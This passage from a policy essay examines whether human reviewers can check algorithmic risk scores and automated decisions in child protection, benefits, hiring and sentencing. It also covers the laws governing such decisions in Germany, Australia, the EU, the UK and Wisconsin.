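| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Among families shown with the same middling score, screeners were about twice as likely to investigate when the score was too low as when it was correct, so they were not following it blindly. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and did so clearly only in the top range. Even there, they investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

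The screeners could do this because they did not depend on the score for their facts. They had heard the caller, and they could open the administrative records that the faulty queries had misread. They had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to reading those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the tool displayed a score with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, for example by listing "previous reports: 0" for a family the screener knew well. Or it might have looked like a reliable summary and discouraged the screener from opening the records.

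It is less clear that the screeners recognised the scores as wrong. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They may have judged these cases for themselves. Yet the tool did change which cases they investigated. They investigated about 45% of all cases before and after it was introduced, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases that should have been labelled mandatory. These results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps screeners learned from working with the scores which parts of a family's history to look at, which would help them even when a particular score was wrong.

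The corrected scores are also an imperfect benchmark. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had changed later, for instance when the county named a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. An investigation can uncover such facts, so a higher corrected score might partly result from the decision to investigate. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues think that changes of this kind mattered less than the faulty queries.

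The investigators' findings support the screeners. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11–15, the agency later offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the others. The agency's own social workers decided whether to offer services, so these decisions are not an independent measure of danger to the child.

### Racial gaps, with and without the score

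Screeners in Allegheny also seem to have reduced racial bias. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the research as showing that the score's decisions would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived and found that the share of cases investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

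In Kentucky, judges' overrides were harsher on Black defendants, so human overrides do not always reduce racial disparities. A narrower racial gap also does not prove that the overrides were right. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily, a formula trained on past reports will overstate those families' risk, and a screener who discounts the score will judge it more accurately. But she might narrow the gap just as much by leaving children in dangerous homes. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know what happened to the children, including those whose cases nobody investigated.

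### A trial that followed children to hospital

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) links child-protection files to hospital records to obtain that information for another American county. Hospitals admit injured children whether or not a social worker has visited them, so this method avoids much of the problem that makes bail decisions hard to study.

The trial covered 4,681 cases. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For families chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

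Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, though the teams investigated no more families overall. The trial was registered in advance. The researcher who led the tool's development supported the study and helps to lead the research programme it belongs to, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the trial.

With the tool, teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Surprisingly, they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to focus on things it did not measure, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think that workers spent less effort searching for a family's history and more on judging the new allegation in light of it. The tool helped most in complicated cases, including those where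 workers said they were unsure.

A score also measures the danger to a child, not how much a visit would reduce it. A family with a long record may score 19, but another investigation would add little if a social worker already visits every week. A family that scores 9 may need one urgently because a violent man has just moved in. The workers could take this into account, unlike a rule that sent investigators to the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They used simulations because the county could not legally or practically let software decide by itself.

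The tool seems to have reduced racial disparities in the workers' decisions. Without it, they investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children of similar risk. With it, they investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, and the researchers could not detect an offsetting rise in harm. Only about 4% of the children were Black, however, so the study could have missed a moderate rise. The simulations suggest that the tool alone would have triggered investigations of Hispanic and low-income children too often, and that the workers protected these children from such investigations.

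### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The results were much less encouraging when researchers asked people to oversee software that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated and others with recommendations from one programmed to be fair.

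Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed advice from a fair system and a discriminatory one equally often, in 55% of cases. It is hard to judge the software's influence from that figure without knowing how often people would have made the same choice unaided. The comparison between the two systems is more informative, because overseers who could recognise discrimination should have rejected the discriminatory system's advice more often, and they did not. The fair system reduced gender bias in participants' decisions, but their own prejudices still affected those decisions.

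Perhaps nobody judging one case at a time could have done much better. Software that slightly favours men will sometimes recommend a man over an equally good woman, and each such recommendation looks like an ordinary close call. As with the bail decisions in Houston, the pattern appears only across many cases, which the employer could examine but a recruiter with one pair of applications cannot.

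The participants were not making public decisions, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefit officer has no profits to protect, though she may have to stay within a budget. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation, which public officials may well need too. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion for people who see one case at a time and have no figures on how the system treats different groups.

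### Software that arranges the reasoning

An official can reject an algorithm's recommendation, but a program at the US Social Security Administration affects decisions at an earlier stage. Examiners who decide new claims for disability benefits must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, from whether the claimant is working to whether she could do any other job. The examiner fills in required fields at each step, and eCAT then produces a standard explanation of the decision.

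Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that this arrangement influences how examiners apply the law, though the law has not changed. The screens determine which options an examiner sees at each stage and in what order she considers the evidence. If the regulations permit a line of reasoning but the screens leave no convenient place for it, she is less likely to pursue it. It will also be missing from the explanation that appeal judges later read, so they cannot tell whether she rejected the argument or never had a chance to make it. Because she did not override anything, the omission will not appear in counts of overrides either.

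Talbert's main example is version 9.0 of eCAT, which the agency altered so that examiners could no longer "inadvertently" use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. The agency did not amend the regulation itself. Talbert treats the change as policy made through software, but the agency's wording suggests that examiners had been misapplying the rule and the software now prevents the mistake. Required fields can also help claimants, for instance by making a hurried examiner deal with a doctor's letter she would otherwise have skipped. Talbert's essay gives no figures on how many eCAT decisions would have come out differently, so it is better evidence of a risk than of actual harm.

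Talbert's second example is stronger. US immigration officers use a risk assessment when deciding whether to detain somebody. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations the software could give, and Talbert cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases. Anyone studying how often officers rejected the software's advice would have missed the agency's larger decision about what the software could recommend.

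Talbert would require public notice and comment for a change to the screens examiners use only if the system is mandatory, limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases and shapes the record that courts review. That seems proportionate, since a court can correct a bad argument it finds in the record but not the absence of a good one that the screen prevented an examiner from writing.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

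The most thorough critic of human oversight is Ben Green of the University of Michigan. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two disputed kinds of risk assessment, one of them the Allegheny tool. Some of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, some require a person to make the final decision, and some require a person's review to be "meaningful".

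Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He later told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

He draws a second criticism from this, which is more about politics than psychology. A legislature that would never let a faulty algorithm decide who gets benefits may accept the same algorithm if an official signs each result. The signature makes the purchase look safe, but the fault remains. When the algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who supposedly had the final say, even though she may have had five minutes to decide, no access to the formula and a manager who questioned every departure from the algorithm's recommendation.

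Albright's work on Kentucky suggests that blame can also move the other way, from judge to algorithm, because judges can defend a decision by saying they followed the recommendation. If blame moves both ways, nobody accepts responsibility for the harm.

Green proposes that governments set conditions on using algorithms rather than give them up or let them run alone. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task. It should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must produce evidence that they can do what it expects of them and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The justification must then pass a democratic public review before the agency may adopt the algorithm.

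Review can be useful even when it is unreliable. A clerk who notices one wrong refusal in five spares that person an appeal, but she may also change decisions that were right. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, and reviewers correct 100 of those. If they also change more than 100 correct decisions to wrong ones, review increases the total number of errors.

| Correct results that reviewers wrongly change | New errors | Errors after review |
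|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 |
| 2% | 190 | 590 |

As with Meehl's cinema formula, most results are right, so even a small rate of unnecessary changes can cancel the benefit of review. An agency can limit the damage by allowing reviewers to overturn only refusals. Their mistakes would then lead to payments to people who do not qualify, which usually does less harm than leaving somebody without food. Child protection has no similarly safe option, because a needless investigation can frighten a family and a child can die if a necessary one is missed.

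The reply also only gives an agency that already uses a tool a reason to keep its reviewers. Green asks whether the promise of review should persuade a legislature to allow the tool in the first place. If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, their review is a poor reason for the legislature to accept the rest.

His reading of the evidence now looks somewhat too bleak. The Allegheny screeners did better than his general description would suggest, and the hospital trial came after his survey. Those results still support his proposal, because they show that oversight can work in one office and fail in another, so an agency has to test it to know whether it works. But his rule would need to allow limited trials. The best evidence about reviewers comes from real staff handling real cases, and an agency could never collect that evidence if it had to have it before using the tool. The county in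 the hospital trial collected it by offering the tool for randomly chosen families and comparing results. One could also object, as Coglianese and Lai do, that agencies never had to prove that unaided officials decide well. A trial with a comparison group would also test how well those officials decide.

### Where checking worked

Staff were best at checking a score when they also had information from another source. The Allegheny screeners had information from the call and the original records, and the teams in the hospital trial discussed what had just happened in the family. An official who sees only the facts that went into the score can repeat the calculation but cannot discover that a fact is wrong or missing.

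An official also needs time to check the recommendation, though perhaps less than one might expect. The teams in the trial had only minutes for each family, but they divided the work, with one person searching a database while another took notes, and the score saved them some of the searching. If an agency introduces a tool and then doubles each official's caseload because decisions have become faster, officials lose the time they need for checking.

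Decision-makers in the trial had full authority to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Screeners in Allegheny had slightly less, because they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory, but they still closed about a third of these cases. Polish clerks faced rules that discouraged changes, assessors using Australia's aged care tool lost the power to change the result, and under the Targeted Compliance Framework no official considered the cancellation. In these last three systems, officials' extra knowledge was of little use.

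Feedback is the condition with the least evidence behind it. Hotline screeners learn what investigators found in the homes they visited, but they learn about a family that wasn't investigated only if somebody calls again. Grimon and Mills built a link to hospital records for their research, and screeners could use it regularly to see which children they had missed. Similarly, regular figures on whom a system recommends could have shown recruiters in the European experiment what they couldn't see from any single application.

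No study has varied these conditions separately, so we don't know which of them an agency could do without. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a further doubt. The Allegheny screeners had learned to judge families before they had a score, and staff who have always worked with one may never acquire that skill. An agency could test this in training by planting false scores in old files whose outcomes it knows and counting how many its newest screeners find. Using false scores in live cases would put children at risk.

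## When the law requires a person to decide

A law can require a person to take part in a decision without giving them any power to change it. Poland's job-centre clerks interviewed every applicant, but the rules discouraged them from changing the profile the software produced. Lawmakers who want human judgment in automated decisions therefore have to decide which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to do.

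### Germany's limit on automated discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision authorises it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. An authority has discretion when it may choose the outcome. For example, once police have established that a car is illegally parked, they may still choose whether to tow it. A margin of judgment is freedom in deciding how a legal term applies. Courts leave an examiner some of this freedom in deciding how good a candidate's essay is, and they intervene only if she exceeds it.

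The wording of section 35a leaves room for software to apply some standards that call for judgment. German courts treat most vague legal words as having one correct application, which they check in full. For example, an authority must close a business if its owner is "unreliable" and closure is necessary to protect the public. Deciding whether the owner is unreliable takes considerable judgment, but the authority has no margin of judgment in the legal sense, because a court will decide the question afresh. The wording of section 35a would therefore allow a legislature to authorise software to decide whether the owner is unreliable.

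Section 35a also does not govern taxes or social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code permits a fully automated decision whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not mention discretion. Section 155 of the Fiscal Code contains a similar test. It also requires an official to look at anything a taxpayer writes in the remarks field of her return that she thinks an official should consider. The software then doesn't need to recognise unusual cases itself, but this helps only taxpayers who know that their case is unusual and can explain why.

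Section 24 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority that uses automation to consider facts that a party reports, if they matter to the case and the automatic procedure would not have found them. A similar duty in South Africa would have let the man who had money for his mother's funeral send in the undertaker's receipt. But he would have received the grant only if the definition of income allowed an official to exclude that money.

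In May 2026, New Zealand's Parliament passed a welfare bill that permits more automation. According to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), software will make straightforward decisions that need no discretion. That is a minister's description of how the government will use the law, and a later minister could describe it differently.

### Policies that must allow for exceptions

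Long before agencies bought software, common-law courts held that an official with discretion under a statute may follow a policy but must stay open to the exceptional case. An official who refuses to consider exceptions "fetters" her discretion, and a court can set her decision aside.

The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders that cost roughly £20 each. The ministry could choose whether to pay grants towards such equipment, and its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords held that the ministry, which had listened to British Oxygen's case, was entitled to refuse. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided the authority will listen to anyone with something new to say.

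The rule thus entitles applicants to a hearing but does not guarantee them an exception. A program could apply the £25 limit lawfully if an official could hear the company's argument about the £4 million and had the power to pay. If nobody can change the program's answer, the authority is no longer considering applicants' arguments. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, quote a similar conclusion from the New South Wales Ombudsman. He considered a system unlawful if it leaves officials unable to exercise a discretion that the statute gives them, or if they do not exercise it in practice. On this view, a system with an override button would still be unlawful if staff signed every draft without reading it. A claimant would struggle to prove this, however, because she sees only her own refusal.

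The rule against fettering discretion protects only the discretion that a statute grants. Australian jobseekers lost their payments unlawfully because the amended law required a decision that no official made. If a statute makes a tool's result binding, the official has no discretion for the rule to protect. Senators who want assessors to be able to override the aged care tool have therefore tried to change the law.

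A requirement that a person decide can also work against the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a man a letter, produced from a computer template, that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his tax debt, including interest. The office later demanded more interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that the man could not rely on the letter because no official had gone through the mental process of making a decision. Australian statutes often avoid this difficulty by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Brennan and colleagues report that by 2024 federal statutes contained 46 provisions for computer decisions, with safeguards that were inconsistent and often absent.

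### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 Parliament allowed the chief executive of the agency that runs it to have software make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The first two cover most of what Germany's section 35a reserves for people. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed software to make such determinations.

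The government's main reason is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and the department says staff could not handle them all manually. The department also expects software to sort supports into groups more consistently.

The definition includes states of mind, which is less radical than it sounds. The agency may not pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived on time and in the approved form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, even though both conditions can be checked with a calendar and a checklist. If the law had authorised only non-evaluative decisions, even this routine check could have been open to challenge. That is a good reason for the definition to include states of mind, but not discretion.

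Before software makes an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" listing circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. A computer must be able to establish the circumstances objectively, and any case outside the list goes to a person. The department gives the example of approving a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's plan. The department argues that truly discretionary cases will therefore stay with people.

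The table applies an invented procedure to four claims. It approves cheap listed equipment and refuses a second wheelchair within five years.

| Claim | Does the list cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap shower stool on the approved list | yes | software approves |
| Custom-built seat that no list mentions | no | a person decides |
| Second wheelchair after two years, because the owner wants a newer model | yes | software refuses |
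| Second wheelchair after two years, because the first burned in a house fire | yes | software refuses |

The procedure handles the custom-built seat well because the list does not cover it, but it fails the woman whose wheelchair burned, because her claim fits a listed circumstance and nothing marks it as exceptional. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the chief executive to be satisfied that the listed outcome must *always* follow. Anyone who took "always" literally would list very few discretionary refusals, because nobody can rule out every exception in advance.

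Automated approvals carry less risk for claimants, and Brennan and colleagues would allow software to exercise discretion where this clearly benefits the person concerned. In May 2026 they complained that all the government's examples were rejections. The revised memorandum includes the approval of cheap equipment, but it also says that software is expected to reject claims that would exceed a person's funding limit.

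### Santow's objections and the new Act

Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, called the automation provisions a "Trojan horse" in a June article written with Sarah Sacher and published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). They do not object to using software for arithmetic, but they are concerned that the law also covers decisions with no single right answer, including what support a person needs, and lets officials set the limits.

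The Act's text supports them on the breadth of the power. Parliament listed four sections of the scheme's law for automation, one of which governs the contents of many participants' plans. The department mentions only sorting supports into groups under that section, but the listing is not confined to that task. The minister can add other provisions by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. If a provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". The department says it listed provisions only where it had worked out the whole process, and that it has not decided how far to automate the new planning system. These statements describe its present plans, and the Act does not make them binding.

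The Act does let the chief executive replace a computer's decision, and backdate the new one, if he or she is satisfied that the original is not "correct or preferable". The chief executive has to do this personally, because the Act forbids delegating the power. The department presents this as the highest level of accountability. Brennan and colleagues expect backlogs, and point out that the chief executive has no duty to consider a request. If only one claim in 10,000 led to a request, there would be about 66 a day, leaving less than seven minutes for each even if the chief executive did nothing else.

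Santow and Sacher also write that the law removes the usual internal review by a more senior officer, but the department says existing rights to review continue. The two accounts may partly describe different things. A claimant can keep the right to ask for a review, but the Act treats the computer's decision as the chief executive's, and no officer in the agency is more senior. The Act also expressly lets the chief executive review such a decision, but it creates no new right of review.

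An individual can do little to enforce other safeguards. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the software makes only decisions a person could lawfully make, and notices must tell people when a computer made the decision. A breach of either duty does not invalidate the decision, so a claimant could not overturn a refusal because her notice failed to mention the computer. The department wanted to avoid uncertainty about thousands of decisions a day, and says courts can still review them.

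Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026) website. The Federal Register of Legislation lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. The department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes two July amendments, which require the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they begin and require an independent review of the Act in 2029. People can read a procedure in seven days, but that is hardly enough time to test it. The department's August summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no further amendments on automation. It describes a new duty to explain a debt and give participants 28 days to respond, which would have helped many people under Robodebt.

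In July 2026 the government also asked the attorney-general to lead work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, iTnews reports. The Robodebt royal commission had recommended such legal reform three years earlier. Parliament gave unusually broad permission to automate decisions before the general safeguards existed.

Agencies have not been open about automation either. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). Disclosure will help people find out that a computer was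 involved, but it does not give anyone the power to correct the result.

### Article 22 and the score that counts as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats decisions differently depending on how much a person actually contributed to them. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make them if a contract requires it or the person affected explicitly consents. That person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the outcome. National or EU law may also authorise automated decisions, including decisions about benefits, if it includes suitable safeguards.

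A company could try to escape Article 22 by paying somebody to sign each result. European data protection authorities addressed this in their 2017 guidelines, which say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Rijo (2026) adds in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it.

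The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain the score, it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. Without the court's ruling, the agency could say that it had made no decision, while the bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

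This reasoning could apply to many decision-support tools in public offices. If job-centre clerks accept nearly every profile, the profile may legally count as the decision, even though a clerk confirms it. The court did not set a percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score. It is unclear whether a weaker influence, like that of Kentucky's recommendations on judges, would be enough.

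Frequent agreement with a score is also an imperfect sign that officials have stopped thinking, because those who weigh every case carefully will still agree with an accurate score most of the time. How they respond to a wrong score is more revealing, as it was at the Allegheny hotline.

### The Uber fine and the British change

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, explains in *Automated decisions* that Uber's software blocked some drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, it stressed that even a temporary block could seriously affect drivers, because they lost their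 income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext. If the authority has the facts right, the case was easy because nobody had reviewed the decisions at all. The fine is therefore little help in judging how much review the law requires.

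The authority's March 2025 draft guidance is more helpful. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the guidance would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use that authority when warranted. The second requirement is much harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to find cases where the software was wrong and check what the reviewer did.

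The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, effective 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. For most automated decisions, the law therefore guarantees human intervention only after the decision, and only to people who ask for it. The rules still depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement", but ministers may make regulations on what counts.

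Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. These limits matter for public administration because an agency can hardly assess a sick or disabled person without health data.

### Article 14 and tools for judges

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that public authorities use to assess people for benefits. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

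These provisions require a person who can change the result. They do not generally require that person to examine each case before the result takes effect, or require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. Much of Green's criticism of oversight policies therefore applies to them too. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

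The Act's high-risk list also includes AI meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply law to facts. According to its preamble, such tools may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The list does not include software for ancillary work, such as removing names from judgments before publication. The classification depends largely on what a developer intended the software for, so it is less clear how these duties apply when a judge privately asks a general chatbot what "landscaping" means.

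The Act's definition of AI creates a larger gap, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. If a European government had used Robodebt's averaging formula, the Act probably would not have covered it, and it might not have covered Australia's aged care tool either. Article 22, by contrast, covers automated decisions about people whatever technique the software uses.

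The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They will apply to AI used in areas such as benefits and courts from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2028.

### A score that may inform a sentence

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so defendants who object to risk scores usually rely on the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors in Wisconsin alleged that Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The risk tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced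 Loomis to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula that its owner kept secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders, not him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but ruled that judges may consider such scores only if they do not use them to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have found that such tools rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

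In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. He may have been right, but he could not easily know. Almost any criminal file contains a serious fact or an earlier offence that a judge can cite as an independent reason, whether or not the score changed the sentence. The *Loomis* test depends mainly on the reasons the judge gives, while the European test in *SCHUFA* depends on how strongly the score affects decisions in practice. Applying the *SCHUFA* test to judges would require comparisons across many cases, like Albright's in Kentucky.

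Wisconsin's rule requires a judge to make the decision and leaves her free to reject the score, but gives her no way to check it. Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his past, but neither he nor the judge could find out how much any answer had raised his score. In the EU, by contrast, a 2025 Court of Justice ruling requires a company that makes automated decisions to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court.
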